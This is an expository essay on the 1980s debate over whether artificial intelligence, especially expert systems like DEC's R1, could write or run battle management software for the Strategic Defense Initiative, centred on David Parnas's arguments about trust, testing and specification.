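# Whether artificial intelligence could write or run SDI battle management software

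## The task of SDI battle management software and what trusting it would mean

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was a United States research programme for a defense against nuclear ballistic missiles. It grew out of a March 1983 speech in which President Ronald Reagan asked scientists for a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The Pentagon's Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO) ran the programme, which most people knew as "Star Wars". The designs under study linked sensors and weapons in orbit and on the ground through a network of computers. Battle management software would detect an attack, track the targets, tell warheads from decoys, assign weapons and judge the results. Some officials hoped that artificial intelligence (AI) would write that software, check it, or make the decisions during the battle. Critics replied that AI would make the software harder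 to understand and trust.

People disagreed about how good the defense had to be. Reagan's words suggest something close to perfect. In its *Summer Study 1985* (1985), the Eastport Study Group, a panel SDIO had appointed to study the computing problem, aimed lower. It expected early deployments to stop enough warheads to leave Soviet planners unsure of success. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated in *SDI* (1988), a study Congress had ordered, that the first system SDIO had in mind might destroy anywhere from a few to a modest fraction of the attacking warheads. A modest goal makes the software's job easier, since a program can miss some warheads and still meet it, but it does not prevent a collapse in performance. The Office of Technology Assessment counted a failure as catastrophic if performance fell to a tenth or less of what the designers expected, as when a defense built to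 stop 10,000 warheads stops 1,000.

### One attack, from launch to impact

In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), David Parnas listed the functions that the software would have to perform. He was a software engineer who had spent more than eight years on programs for military aircraft. His list is easiest to follow by going through a single attack.

The boost phase, when the rocket engines burn, lasts several minutes. The exhaust gives off so much energy that satellites can easily find the missile, which is a large, fragile target still carrying all its warheads. During this phase the software must give rapid and reliable warning, determine where the attack comes from and its probable targets, and start calculating trajectories. It must also start firing almost at once. In a hypothetical example from the Office of Technology Assessment, three launches within a minute make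 the computers ready to fire immediately, and they launch interceptors when they detect a fourth.

Once the engines stop, the missile releases a "bus", a small vehicle that carries about ten warheads and sets each on a slightly different path. A bus designed to beat a defense would also release decoys. Many accounts treat this period as a separate post-boost phase. An interceptor must already be on its way to catch the bus before it empties.

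Aiming an interceptor is mostly a matter of predicting where its target will be. An interceptor flying at 8 kilometres a second needs 250 seconds to reach a point 2,000 kilometres away. In that time, a warhead travels 1,750 kilometres, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's figures. The software therefore keeps a "track file" of every object's past motion, uses it to calculate where the object will be, and sends corrections to the interceptor in flight.

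The midcourse phase follows, in which the warheads coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. The hardest task in this phase, and of all those listed, is discrimination, which means telling real warheads from decoys and debris. There might be hundreds of thousands of decoys, and they might look much like warheads to infrared, optical and radar sensors. As objects pass from one satellite's view into another's, the computers have to recognise when two satellites are watching the same object, or they will count it twice or lose it. They also have to assign weapons to targets and control each weapon in detail. After each shot they must judge whether it succeeded, so that they remove only destroyed targets from the list.

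The terminal phase begins when the warheads enter the atmosphere, and it may last as little as 40 seconds. Air slows the light decoys more than the heavy warheads, which makes them far easier to tell apart, but little time remains to intercept the warheads. Computers on the ground take over the track files from space and direct fast rockets at the remaining warheads. Missiles launched from submarines may have almost no midcourse phase, which removes the longest of the three opportunities to intercept them.

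In a real attack, some missiles would be launching while the warheads of others were coasting or falling, so the software would have to handle all the phases at once, defend its own satellites, and reroute messages around the ones it had lost. Adams, in *A Framework for Understanding the Strategic Defense Initiatives' Software Debates*, a 1990 naval postgraduate thesis, described an attack with thousands of launches, tens of thousands of warheads and hundreds of thousands of decoys, all within about 30 minutes. The Fletcher panel, which studied missile defense for the Pentagon in 1983, estimated that the software would take 10 million lines, and according to Adams some later analysts put it above 40 million. For comparison, the software that runs combat on the Navy's Aegis ships came to about 2 million instructions.

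### What set this software apart

The objection was less about the software's size than about six features that Parnas said made it unlike any other. Nobody could know the characteristics of the attacker's missiles and decoys for certain before the battle, so programmers would have to build in assumptions that the enemy could prove wrong during the attack. The attack would disable an unpredictable share of the computers, sensors and links, so nobody could know in advance what equipment the program would be running on. Nobody could test the system under realistic conditions before its first use. The battle would be too short for anyone to find and repair a fault, whereas the Navy had flown programmers to its ships by helicopter to make such repairs. The calculations would have to meet absolute deadlines, though nobody could predict the workload or how much computing power would be left. Finally,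 the weapons and sensors, most of them with large programs of their own, would keep changing independently for years after deployment.

Some of these features are fairly ordinary on their own. Parnas himself granted that many military programs have hard deadlines. But together they would have made SDI software skip the part of normal development that makes programs dependable. In Parnas's account, programmers do not expect a program to be right the first time. They run it, watch it fail, repair it, and release it when new errors turn up slowly enough for management to accept. Users then find the remaining errors.

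On 28 June 1985 Parnas resigned from SDIO's Panel on Computing in Support of Battle Management, which became known as the Eastport Study Group. With his letter, he submitted eight short essays explaining why he believed the software would not be trustworthy.

### Writing the program and running the battle

AI could either write the battle management software or run the battle itself. Software written by AI in the years before any battle might be conventional code with no AI in it, which engineers would have time to read, test and debate. If AI ran the battle, it would decide during the attack which objects are warheads and what to shoot at them. The AI system would then be part of what has to be trusted, and nobody could check its decisions in the half hour the attack lasts. An argument against one of these uses does not necessarily apply to the other.

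Running the system without AI would still not have put people in charge. The Office of Technology Assessment found only four points at which the designs of the time might let a human intervene. A person could move the system from peacetime to alert, release the weapons, or perhaps switch to a back-up method of calculation if the system was misbehaving badly. A commander might also choose among prepared tactics for the terminal phase after seeing how the earlier phases had gone. Nobody could approve shots one at a time when hundreds or thousands of interceptors might have to be launched within minutes. Even the switch to a back-up was doubtful, since few existing systems allowed one. The operator usually could not interpret the situation in time, and allowing the switch made the software more complicated.

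So the choice for running the battle was mostly between a program that carries out calculations engineers have worked out from physics and written down step by step, and one that makes judgments using methods from AI. Either would act too fast for anyone to supervise, so trust in it would have to depend almost entirely on what people could establish about the program beforehand.

### Working, and being known to work

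Much of the argument over SDI depends on the difference between whether a program works and whether anyone can know beforehand that it will. A very able team might write battle management software with no fatal flaw and still be unable to show that it had none. In *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*, Mohr (1985) reported Parnas's resignation for *The New York Times* and quoted him as saying that "we wouldn't trust the system if we did build it".

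Parnas held that the software could not be built and that nobody could trust it if it were. A machine that wrote far better programs than people do would be strong evidence against the first claim. It might barely weaken the second, which rests on what the defenders could not find out about the attack and could not rehearse.

Trust in the software would matter even if it worked, because governments would have acted on their expectations of it long before any battle. The Office of Technology Assessment recorded two views of what would count as disaster. The defense analyst Charles Zraket thought the system had to be credible enough in peacetime that nobody would ever attack it. Parnas feared that the United States would base its defense on the system and then discover a major flaw. On either view, part of the software's purpose is to give reasons for confidence.

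Software can contain errors and still be trustworthy. Supporters and critics agreed that so large a program would contain errors, but disagreed over whether any of them would be fatal. The Office of Technology Assessment took up a definition suggested by Parnas, under which software is trustworthy to the degree that one can be confident that the probability of a catastrophic flaw is acceptably low. For example, the standard might be a chance of less than one in 1,000 that an unacceptable flaw survives the tests. To estimate that chance, testers must draw random samples from all the situations the program could meet, so they must know what those situations are, including the enemy's weapons and tricks.

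People come to trust most complicated systems through long use. Supporters of SDI often cited the telephone network, which is enormous, full of software and very dependable. Engineers who designed and maintained its switching systems told Congress that new equipment rarely performed reliably when first installed, however rigorous the tests, and that new software had about one error per thousand lines. The network keeps working despite these faults because callers can redial and engineers can take a switching centre out of service for repairs, but a missile defence would have no equivalent of either during a nuclear attack.

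The Eastport Study Group, the panel that Parnas left, accepted that only war could fully test a strategic defense, but observed that the same is true of the American missile force, which people do trust. If one kind of missile has hit its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can estimate how many would hit in a full attack, because one missile's malfunction does not generally cause another's. The panel therefore wanted a defense made of loosely connected parts, so that tests of a few parts would indicate how all of them would perform. In the cases it examined, it estimated the benefit of close coordination at only about 20 percent, though the Office of Technology Assessment noted that nobody had released the analysis behind that number. The panel concluded that the software was feasible for a defense designed this way.

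This is the best answer to Parnas from his own time, but it has a weakness. Missiles fail more or less at random, whereas a program fails when a particular input triggers a particular error, and the Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that a copy of the program fails in exactly the same way under the same conditions. A hundred battle stations running the same program could operate independently and still all mistake the same new decoy for a warhead. The panel also put great faith in simulation. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that success in simulated battles would give some confidence, but that no one could measure how much, and it found no highly reliable way to show that the software would work properly when first used.

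Engineers judge whether a program works against a specification, a precise statement of what it must do. Verification checks that the program meets the specification, and validation checks that the specification is the right one. Suppose a program that controls the heating in a house is specified to keep the rooms at 19 degrees from six in the morning until eleven at night, and to keep the boiler off at all other times. Engineers could verify a program this small completely. But on a night of hard frost the boiler stays off, as specified, and the pipes burst. Verification could not have caught the mistake, because it was in the specification.

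A specification for battle management software would have to state, among many other things, how a warhead differs from a decoy. If the attacker used a new kind of decoy, a program could meet its specification fully and still let the warheads through. The defenders would discover the flaw during the attack, when they might not have time to correct it.

Parnas wrote an essay on each of three techniques because others had already proposed them as ways around these problems. The techniques were artificial intelligence; automatic programming, in which a computer produces the program from a description of what is wanted; and program verification, by which he meant mathematical proof that a program meets its specification. Mohr said at the time that people often discussed these possibilities. An SDIO official told Mohr that current programming techniques would probably not be reliable, and that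 SDIO had asked Parnas and the other panel members to look for new ones.

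## What SDI officials and military researchers hoped AI would do

Some people at SDIO expected the new techniques to come from AI. Major Simon Worden, an officer there, said "a human programmer can't do this" and expected new AI systems to write the software. Any program also needs debugging, he added, and "that would have to be AI too". Herbert Lin, a research fellow at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), quoted him in an article for *Technology Review*, and Neumann (1985) passed the remark on to computer scientists in *Forum on Risks to the Public in Computer Systems*, an emailed newsletter. Lin was a sceptic. He told Mohr that "no program works the first time", and an early draft of his *Software for ballistic missile defense* (1985) had asked in its title whether the problem was insoluble.

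Worden and the critics agreed that the job was too big for human programmers. The critics concluded that the country should not rely on such software, while Worden concluded that AI was needed to program it. His answer addresses how to produce the program, but not how anyone would know that the AI debugger had found the errors that mattered.

### AI as programmer

Others shared Worden's hope. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Harvest and Seedtime in C3I* (1985), a report on the Air Force division that developed command and communications systems, predicted that machines would soon take over much of the programming and do it better than people.

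A Pentagon advisory panel had already made a more careful case in the Defense Science Board's *Military Applications of New-Generation Computing Technologies* (1984). The panel, led by Rockefeller University president Joshua Lederberg, was mainly interested in expert systems, programs that draw conclusions by applying if-then rules taken from human experts. It reasoned that helping to write and maintain software might be the most important thing expert systems could do, because every other military use of computers depends on sound software.

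The task force had two kinds of tool in mind. One would simplify programming and debugging. The other would translate machine code back into a higher-level language that people could audit. If someone had changed a piece of code by hand without adequately explaining the change, the tool would be unable to translate that piece and would mark it for inspection. The task force was worried about sabotage as well as mistakes. It thought existing programs of this type, though improvised, showed the approach was feasible. The proposal was more modest than Worden's and easier to defend, because people would still read the code, with AI's help.

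William Perry, a former head of Pentagon research, and Duane Adams wrote the task force's appendix on missile defense. They expected the software linking hundreds of computers to be "the China Wall of the software world", and thought it could take as long to build as the wall did with the tools of the day. They therefore wanted a major effort to automate software development, including knowledge-based tools to help generate tests and modify programs.

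### AI in the battle

The case for using AI in the battle itself came mainly from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays for long-range military research. DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), published seven months after Reagan's speech, proposed spending about $600 million over five years on AI and the computers to run it.

The plan illustrated the need with a story from a recent conflict. One side had a computer-controlled radar that was supposed to follow aircraft through any manoeuvre. The other side, which owned the same radar, sent its aircraft in groups of four that split in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar jittered around the middle of the group until it had lost all four. The solution was logically simple, but the troops had no way to program it. Engineers at home had to recreate the situation, write and test a correction, and fly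 it out. This took several days, even as a crash effort.

DARPA blamed the limits of existing software on "inflexible program logic" and expected expert systems to do better. Users would be able to change the rules quickly when the enemy did something new, and the systems would be able to explain their decisions. DARPA's plan called missile defense an "extremely stressing" case because the situation would be complex and unpredictable, and the system would have to react so fast that the country would probably have to rely almost completely on automation. DARPA saw these demands as a reason to develop AI. Parnas later described the problem in much the same way, but took it as a reason not to trust the resulting system.

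The plan's detailed example of battle management was a system for the commander of an aircraft carrier group. It would build a picture of the battle area from all the available data and rank the enemy's possible intentions, giving reasons. It would then generate possible courses of action, simulate the likely outcome of each, and explain their merits. Once the commander chose one, the system would write and send out the orders, compare events with the simulation, and revise its own rules after each phase of the fighting. DARPA estimated that this would take 20,000 rules, compared with an average of 2,000 in existing expert systems, and 10 billion instructions a second, at least 250 times what the most powerful conventional computers could manage.

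According to the plan, much of this hardware and software would also support missile defense "with different data". That was optimistic, because the carrier system depends on a commander with time to read its explanations and choose, and it learns from one phase of a battle to the next. A missile attack would leave no time for either. Nobody had the data for missile defense either, since no one had ever fought such a battle.

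Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, made larger promises to Congress, according to a trade-press report that Newman (1984) posted online as *Strategic Computing in Electronic News 3/19/84*. He described computers with up to 10,000 times the capability of existing hardware and said the future balance of military power "could well depend" on using "superintelligent computers" to control advanced weapons.

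Lederberg's task force supported DARPA's programme, but it warned against believing that anyone knew exactly how to make a computer understand a changing battle well enough to plan for it. It said computer scientists could so far handle only "toy problems" of this kind. According to the task force, a typical laboratory demonstration might have 100 rules and 10,000 items of data and could take a day to respond, while a life-or-death system would need 10,000 rules and 10 million items and would have to respond within one second.

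Until recently each rule had cost about $1,000 to build, so 10,000 rules would cost some $10 million, which SDI could have afforded. The harder problem was finding experts to supply the rules. John Cushman, a retired Army general on the task force, observed in his appendix on battle management that, unlike medicine, modern warfare on land, at sea and in the air has no real experts with long practical experience, because nobody has fought it. He proposed to create some by having commanders fight realistic simulated battles. Engineers would question the ones who did well and turn their answers into rules. This is a sensible way to collect judgment about familiar forces, but for missile defense the experts would have learned to beat whatever enemy the simulation's designers had imagined, so their rules would contain the designers' guesses about Soviet decoys and tactics.

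Perry and Duane Adams doubted that the battle called for AI in the first place. A missile defense, they wrote, "does not appear to need machine intelligence" to carry out its mission. They expected engineers to understand the calculations for tracking targets, assigning weapons and judging kills well enough to program them in the ordinary way. They also thought AI methods would be slower than straightforward calculation, at a moment when seconds counted. They did see some useful supporting roles:

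- watching the world situation in peacetime and helping leaders to explore ways of avoiding a nuclear exchange;
- supplying rules of thumb for assigning weapons when working out the best assignment would take too long;
- interpreting images of the "bus" as it released its warheads, to help tell them from decoys;
- diagnosing and repairing faults in satellites that might have to run unattended for ten years.

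The third of these, discrimination, is a large exception because it was the hardest task in the battle. Even so, two specialists who had studied missile defense for a task force enthusiastic about AI wanted automation mainly to help write the software, and wanted mostly conventional programs to run during the battle. They spoke only for themselves, and the task force warned on each appendix that other members might disagree. It said its members disagreed mainly about how soon the applications could arrive.

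### What people inside the Defense Department expected

For her master's thesis, *Applications of Artificial Intelligence to the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1985), Captain Lorraine Gozzo of the US Air Force held about forty interviews at military laboratories, the SDI office and other defense organisations to find out what the people doing the work thought. She left out people from outside the Defense Department because she expected them to be less willing to talk, so the thesis contains little about what independent AI researchers believed. She warned readers that she was reporting opinions and not "concrete facts".

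The interviews showed that the department had few AI specialists. Almost everyone had worked with AI for less than three years, and only one person had a degree in it. A few had taken short courses, but most had learned about AI on the job, and some said they did not know enough to answer the interviewer's questions about it.

SDI officials and military researchers still had high hopes for AI. They most often named expert systems and closely related "knowledge-based" systems, automatic programming, and programs that understand human language. They thought AI could sort warheads from decoys and debris, assign weapons to targets and sensors to objects, and keep satellites working. One predicted that the software would need so many lines of code that an expert system would have to help write it. Most agreed that SDI would inevitably use AI, and Gozzo made this her main conclusion. She had also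 planned to rank the possible uses by criteria such as risk and reliability, but found none mature enough to rate.

The interviewees thought AI was inevitable largely because a missile defense must react within minutes or seconds, which people cannot do. This shows only that the system must be automatic, and an ordinary program is automatic too. Gozzo wrote that AI techniques were faster and more efficient than any other computer programs. Nine months earlier, Perry and Duane Adams had told the Pentagon the opposite. Figures from the time support Perry and Adams. DARPA reported that existing expert systems applied only 50 to 100 rules a second, and that a single rule could take tens of thousands of machine instructions.

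Some of the interviewees pointed out that discrimination depends heavily on knowing in advance what to look for, and that what appears in a war may be new. One thought AI was merely "in vogue" and that the public would lose interest within a few years.

Their most serious doubts were about testing. The software had "no room for error," but several people said that no one could fully test an expert system because there were too many possible combinations of inputs and rules. Gozzo added that nobody knew how to validate AI software, or even software without AI. One interviewee estimated that testing a single process would take 10,000 lines of code, and the system might have thousands of processes. At that rate, the test programs alone would come to tens of millions of lines, as many as the largest estimates for the battle management software itself.

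Most of their remedies involved more AI. Automatic programming could write the test code, AI programs inside the system could check it periodically and report failures, and knowledge-based simulators could run it through imaginary battles. One person thought the only real test was to "fly it". AI might well have made the tests easier to write, but the people proposing the AI remedies had just said they did not know how to test AI.

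They also disagreed about whether a human should take part in the decision. Some said the system had to act alone because no person could decide in the time available. Others said the public would never accept a defense with no person in control. One expected the government to announce that humans were in control when in practice they would not be. Most said a person could safely take part in peacetime, but that in a crisis an expert system would make the decisions and a human could only override it. One of them said to "keep him in the loop but out of the way". This kind of override has the same weakness as the switch to a back-up program, and the person would also have to judge the expert system by information that the same system had sorted and interpreted.

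### Research, or a different problem

Mohr spoke to Commander James Offutt, the SDIO's deputy director for battle management, to whom Parnas had addressed his resignation. Offutt did not think the weakness of existing techniques was damaging, because SDI was a research programme meant to find better ones. He was convinced that computer simulation of possible events could provide realistic tests.

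This is a reasonable reply to arguments based only on the failings of existing methods, because research sometimes removes such failings. It is weaker against Parnas's point that the defenders could not know what the enemy would do, since a simulation contains only the attacks its designers have thought of. Parnas had told Offutt that software experts who disagreed would be easy to find, and that many of them saw SDI as a "pot of gold" for research.

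John McCarthy, the Stanford researcher who gave artificial intelligence its name, also objected to the claim that the task was impossible. In messages that Neumann reprinted, he said he had no position on whether SDI was feasible, though he hoped it could be made to work. But he knew of no accepted principle of computer science showing that a mathematically possible program could not be written and debugged. He suggested that new techniques combining simulation with automated theorem proving might help to verify the program. Parnas replied that McCarthy had not read his essays. In this exchange he argued only that the program could not be trusted, because nobody could know with confidence that it met its specification or that the specification was right. Even if McCarthy's suggestion succeeded, it would help with the specification only if simulation could reveal what was missing from it.

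The panel Parnas had left was more pessimistic about AI than Worden was. Jim Horning, a computer scientist at Digital Equipment Corporation, had read Parnas and wanted to hear the other side, so he spent 13 August 1985 with the panel's members in Marina del Rey, California. Neumann published Horning's account of the visit. Horning found the members serious and aware that they lacked the expertise to solve the software problem themselves. They accepted that existing techniques could not produce the software the Fletcher panel had described, and that AI, automatic programming and program verification together would not solve the problem.

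Panel members hoped instead to change the problem by letting the needs of the software determine the design of the whole defense. Each weapons platform could act on its own and treat messages from the others as hints, so that a broken link would do less harm. Platforms could also watch their neighbours and restart any that seemed to be malfunctioning. Some members argued that the defense could tolerate the failure of individual weapons if it had enough of them, or even that it only had to be credible enough to deter an attack. Horning cautioned that these were passing remarks as he remembered them, not the panel's official views. But they point towards the loosely connected defense that the Eastport Study Group recommended in December.

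Horning thought the members put too much faith in money. They believed that the project's budget, which might be close to a trillion dollars, could overcome any technical obstacle. He told them that software research was short of first-rate people, and that a sudden increase in funding would at first slow it down by turning researchers into administrators. He also warned that every tenfold increase in a program's size brings new problems, so experiments with million-line prototypes could not guarantee success with ten million lines. Richard Lipton, a member of the panel, complained that physicists, if offered billions of dollars, would promise to improve lasers by a factor of a billion, while computer scientists would not promise to improve software production by even a factor of ten or a hundred.

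One proposal was to put the software in orbit five or ten years before the weapons to observe how it behaved. Someone objected that this would not test its most important functions, which would operate only during an attack. Horning would not have taken responsibility for producing the software, but he could not say flatly that no program could control a missile defense, because that depended on how much the country required of it. He expected reliability to suffer most, because it is harder to see before deployment than a system's other qualities and probably the hardest to fix afterwards.

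## Expert systems as battle managers

Parnas objected most strongly to expert systems, the kind of AI that SDI officials and military researchers named most often. He thought the way people built them made their behaviour hard to predict, a serious fault in a program that nobody can try out before a war. Whether he was right depends partly on how an expert system reaches its answers.

### How the rules produce an answer

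An expert system has a knowledge base of facts and if-then rules about a subject, and an inference engine that applies the rules to each case. As Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) explained in *Expert Systems*, such a program usually follows ready-made tactics instead of reasoning from first principles. This saves time, but the program has no other way to solve a problem when none of its rules fits.

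The best-known expert system of the period was R1, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a computer manufacturer. McDermott's *The Formative Years* (1981) describes how its engine works. A working memory holds the facts about the current case. On each cycle the engine checks every rule against those facts, picks one whose conditions they satisfy, and carries out its action. This changes the working memory, so different rules may apply on the next cycle. When several rules apply, R1 relies heavily on a preference for special cases. If one rule matches everything that another matches and more, the engine picks the more specific rule.

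Suppose engineers want a program like this to label objects coasting through space. They start with five invented rules:

1. If the object cools quickly, then it is light.
2. If the object cools slowly, then it is heavy.
3. If the object is light, then label it a decoy.
4. If the object is heavy and spins steadily, then label it a warhead.
5. If the object is heavy and tumbles, then label it a decoy (it is probably a piece of the rocket).

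The sensors report that an object cools slowly, spins steadily, and left the bus at the same moment as another object. On the first cycle only rule 2 applies, so the engine adds "heavy" to working memory. Rule 4 now applies as well, so on the second cycle the engine labels the object a warhead and stops.

Intelligence analysts then learn that the enemy has put small heaters inside its balloon decoys to make them cool as slowly as warheads. They also learn that the bus releases these balloons in pairs. The engineers add a rule for the new case:

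6. If the object is heavy, spins steadily and left the bus together with another object, then label it a decoy.

The same object now gets the opposite label. On the second cycle rules 4 and 6 both apply, and the engine selects rule 6 because it has all the conditions of rule 4 and one more. Rule 4 is unchanged, but it no longer decides this case. If the bus releases a real warhead beside a balloon, the new program will ignore the warhead, though the old one would have shot at it. The rules also have gaps. When the sensors cannot measure how fast an object cools, neither rule 1 nor rule 2 applies, and the object never gets a label.

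An engineer can find these problems in a six-rule program by reading it, but this soon becomes impossible as the program grows. Thirty yes-or-no conditions can combine in 2<sup>30</sup> (1,073,741,824) ways. A computer that tried a thousand combinations a second would take about twelve days to try them all, or about 35 years with ten more conditions. Many of the combinations could never occur in practice, but someone would have to know the right answer for each one that could, which supports the doubts of Gozzo's interviewees about testing.

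Testing a sample of cases reveals less about software than about many other engineered systems. Parnas pointed out that in systems engineers can describe with continuous mathematics, a small change in the input always causes a correspondingly small change in the output. Tests at a few points therefore reveal a good deal about the points between them. In software, a small change in the input can cause a large change in the output. In the example, a single extra fact about how the object left the bus changes its classification from warhead to decoy. Conventional programs have the same problem, so it is a reason for caution about all battle management software, not only expert systems.

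### Why people wanted expert systems

R1 was a good example of what the technique could do. DEC let its customers choose from a long list of parts, so most of the computers it sold were one of a kind, and someone had to work out how the 90 or so components of each order would fit together. The company had tried several times to write a conventional program for the job and failed. McDermott had a prototype of about 250 rules after three months' work, and a version good enough for the factory after less than a person-year of work. He attributed the earlier failures to the large amount of detailed knowledge the task required.

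He also found that new knowledge was easy to add once he had extracted it from the experts, because each rule specifies when it applies. DARPA's 1983 plan had relied on this property. In the invented example, the engineers dealt with the heated balloons by adding one line, without having to redesign anything.

The rules are also fairly easy to read, and the program can explain a conclusion by listing the rules it used. In the example, the first version could report that the object is a warhead because it is heavy and spins steadily, and that it is heavy because it cools slowly. A physicist who had never written a program could see that the weak step is the inference from slow cooling to weight. Engineers could read such explanations after every simulated battle and correct the reasoning.

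Speed was harder to promise. R1 seldom had to search among alternatives, because it usually knew enough at each step to recognise what to do next. Even so, the example applies two rules to label one object, so labelling 100,000 objects would take 200,000 rule applications. At 100 rules a second, the best rate DARPA reported for existing systems, this would take 33 minutes, longer than the midcourse phase. DARPA's goal was 12,000 rules a second, according to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of the agency's programme of that name. At that rate the job would take 17 seconds. Supporters could reasonably expect faster computers to solve this problem, and Parnas did not base his argument on it.

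### Two meanings of AI

Parnas began by separating two things that people called AI. He defined AI-1 as the use of computers to solve problems that previously only human intelligence could solve. AI-2 is a way of programming in which engineers study human experts, ask them for their rules of thumb, and write a program that follows those rules. Software that recognises speech by calculating probabilities is only AI-1, while a program that uses rules of thumb on a problem with a known exact solution is only AI-2.

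Parnas had seen outstanding work in AI-1, but he found no technique specific to the field that SDI could use. The best researchers studied the physical and logical constraints of one problem and solved it with ordinary scientific methods, so their successful work on speech offered no method for tracking missiles. He added that the meaning of AI-1 changes over time. People in the Middle Ages thought arithmetic required intelligence, and we stop calling a program AI once we understand how it works. Some AI researchers took a similar view. Roland and Shiman report that Allen Newell, one of the field's founders, agreed late in his career to help with a program for running the below-decks work of an aircraft carrier, and answered "none" when a colleague asked how much AI was in it.

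This part of the argument is sound, but it shows only that calling a program AI is no reason to expect it to succeed. It does not rule out a good program for discrimination, and one that did the job with physics and statistics would itself count as AI-1. The two definitions also do not easily cover systems that learn from data, whose makers do not write down experts' rules.

Parnas objected mainly to AI-2. He wrote that the rules people give turn out to be inconsistent, incomplete and inaccurate. Programmers discover these faults one case at a time and add a new rule whenever the old ones fail, until they have a program whose behaviour they do not understand well and cannot easily predict. He trusted such programs even less than badly organised conventional ones: "One never knows when the program will fail." Whenever he examined a researcher's claims closely, he found rules that handled a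 few obvious cases. The researcher had demonstrated those cases and left the others for future work.

Supporters usually answered by pointing to a system that a company used every day. Parnas complained that it was always the same one, a program for configuring DEC's VAX computers (R1, which DEC later called XCON). The problem did not sound difficult to him, because engineers had designed VAX computers from parts they understood well. He had also read, in a paper he did not name, that the program had become a "maintenance nightmare". He believed that good software engineering could produce a better program.

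### What happened to R1

The papers by R1's developers and others who studied it support Parnas's point about incomplete rules. McDermott learned the task from a DEC engineer and two manuals, and his prototype could configure simple orders correctly. He guessed that it had about half the knowledge it needed. He then gave it harder orders and showed the results to DEC's experts. Whenever they found a mistake, he asked what the program should have done, and the conversation usually produced several new rules, most of them about related situations that the expert had not thought to mention. Five months later R1 had about 750 rules, three times as many as the prototype. McDermott was surprised that special situations required twice as much knowledge as the basic task.

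In the autumn of 1979 DEC tested R1 on its 50 most recent orders. Six experts checked the output, spending eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about an hour on each of the rest. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Ten concerned finer details than human configurers normally worked out. The experts were extremely impressed and expected R1 to do better than people, whose attention sometimes lapses. DEC began using it regularly in January 1980.

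R1 got at least 38 of the 50 orders right, even if every mistake fell in a different order, which met the 75 percent target McDermott had agreed to. That is a good result for a factory, where technicians will notice if a cabinet has no room for a part. The test also showed how much R1 depended on repair. The experts worked through the orders in groups of ten, and after each group the developers corrected the faults and reran the failed orders, so the test did not measure how reliable any single version was.

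R1 continued to grow. According to Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, it had 6,200 rules by 1987, and about half of them changed every year. That is about 60 a week. Soloway and colleagues considered its performance satisfactory but said it was becoming harder to change. DEC had designed a new rule-based language, RIME, to make its successor easier to maintain. *Modeling Object Oriented Constraint Programs in Z*, a later paper on configuration software, reports 17,000 rules in 1989. Either the program nearly tripled in two years or the two papers counted rules differently.

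Wright (1993) wrote that the most serious drawback to emerge after DEC put R1 to use was the effort of keeping its rules up to date, consistent and valid. Much of that effort came from changes in DEC's products, which any program would have had to keep up with. DEC estimated that 40 to 50 percent of R1's knowledge about the products changed each year. But the form of the rules made the job harder. One that McDermott printed as an example has eight conditions, and several depend on what the program has already done, such as which module it has decided to place next. Other rules determine whether those conditions are met, so an engineer who understands this rule still cannot tell when it will fire without knowing what the others do.

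Parnas was therefore broadly right about maintenance, though "nightmare" leaves out that the program worked. Roland and Shiman report that by the mid-1980s DEC believed R1 was saving it $40 million a year. Parnas's suggestion that the problem was easy is less well supported. R1 typically took about 1,000 steps to configure a computer, with an average of three possible paths at each step, and DEC's conventional programs had already failed. Those failures do not prove that better engineers would have failed too. Still, when R1 became hard to maintain, DEC wrote better-organised rules instead of giving up on rules.

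The most important difference between the two tasks is that the enemy controls the facts in missile defense, whereas DEC designed the parts, published the manuals and knew when a product would change.

### Experts on something nobody has seen

An expert system needs a human expert to imitate, and Parnas doubted that SDI could find one for its hardest task. He asked whether anyone could look at missiles in flight and reliably tell the warheads from the decoys. If nobody could, the program's rules would be hard to check as well as to write. R1 improved because DEC's experts could see what was wrong with a proposed layout, but an engineer would have no similar way to tell whether an unfamiliar object had been correctly labeled a decoy.

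Physicists could supply the rules instead, since they know how heavy and light objects cool, spin and reflect radar. The first two rules in the invented example are physics of this kind. But an enemy can change the property that a rule depends on, as with the heated balloons. Relying on physicists also removes much of the reason for using an expert system. If they understand the problem well enough to state the rules, engineers can often program the calculation directly, which is what Perry and Duane Adams had recommended for most of the battle.

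The United States could also have flown its own warheads and decoys past its sensors and let people study the results. Some of those people would have become experts on American decoys. How well their skill applied to Soviet decoys would have depended on how closely Soviet designers had followed the same ideas, which nobody could have measured in advance.

Parnas's objection applies only to tasks that have no human experts, and some of the tasks in battle management software did have them. The engineers who build a satellite know a great deal about how it breaks down, so an expert system for diagnosing its faults could have drawn on their knowledge. The objection also does not prove that a machine could never do what no person can. A program might find differences in sensor data that people cannot see, but its makers would have to base it on something other than the rules of human experts.

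### Doubts among AI researchers

Parnas was an outsider to AI, but some leading people in the field had similar worries. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a 1984 conference panel on whether AI had promised too much. The speakers did not discuss SDI. Drew McDermott of Yale, who opened the session, described a worst case in which DARPA's Strategic Computing programme collapsed within five years, companies lost interest and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. He did not think this likely, but he reported deep unease among researchers who had been in the field for more than a few years.

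Roger Schank, also of Yale, said he did not much believe in expert systems. He described a property developer who wanted to build an industrial park for companies that made them. The developer thought an expert system contained everything a person knew and would behave just like that person. He maintained this even after Schank told him that nobody knew how to do that yet.

B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University made a more technical criticism. He said researchers had very weak theories of knowledge and even weaker ones of how to use it, yet people looked at a few working systems and assumed they only needed more of the same. He mocked the idea that faster machines would be enough: "Let's run 30,000 rules." DARPA's goal was a system of that size. Chandrasekaran thought current methods suited problems that require a lot of knowledge but little problem solving. That describes configuring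 a VAX much better than managing a missile battle, in which the software would have to keep reassigning weapons as targets appeared and satellites failed.

Chandrasekaran also suggested that a company might study its own expertise to build an expert system, then discover that it did not need one because eighteen rules or a simple program would do. Parnas had made a similar point about the VAX program, but Chandrasekaran counted the discovery as a benefit of AI.

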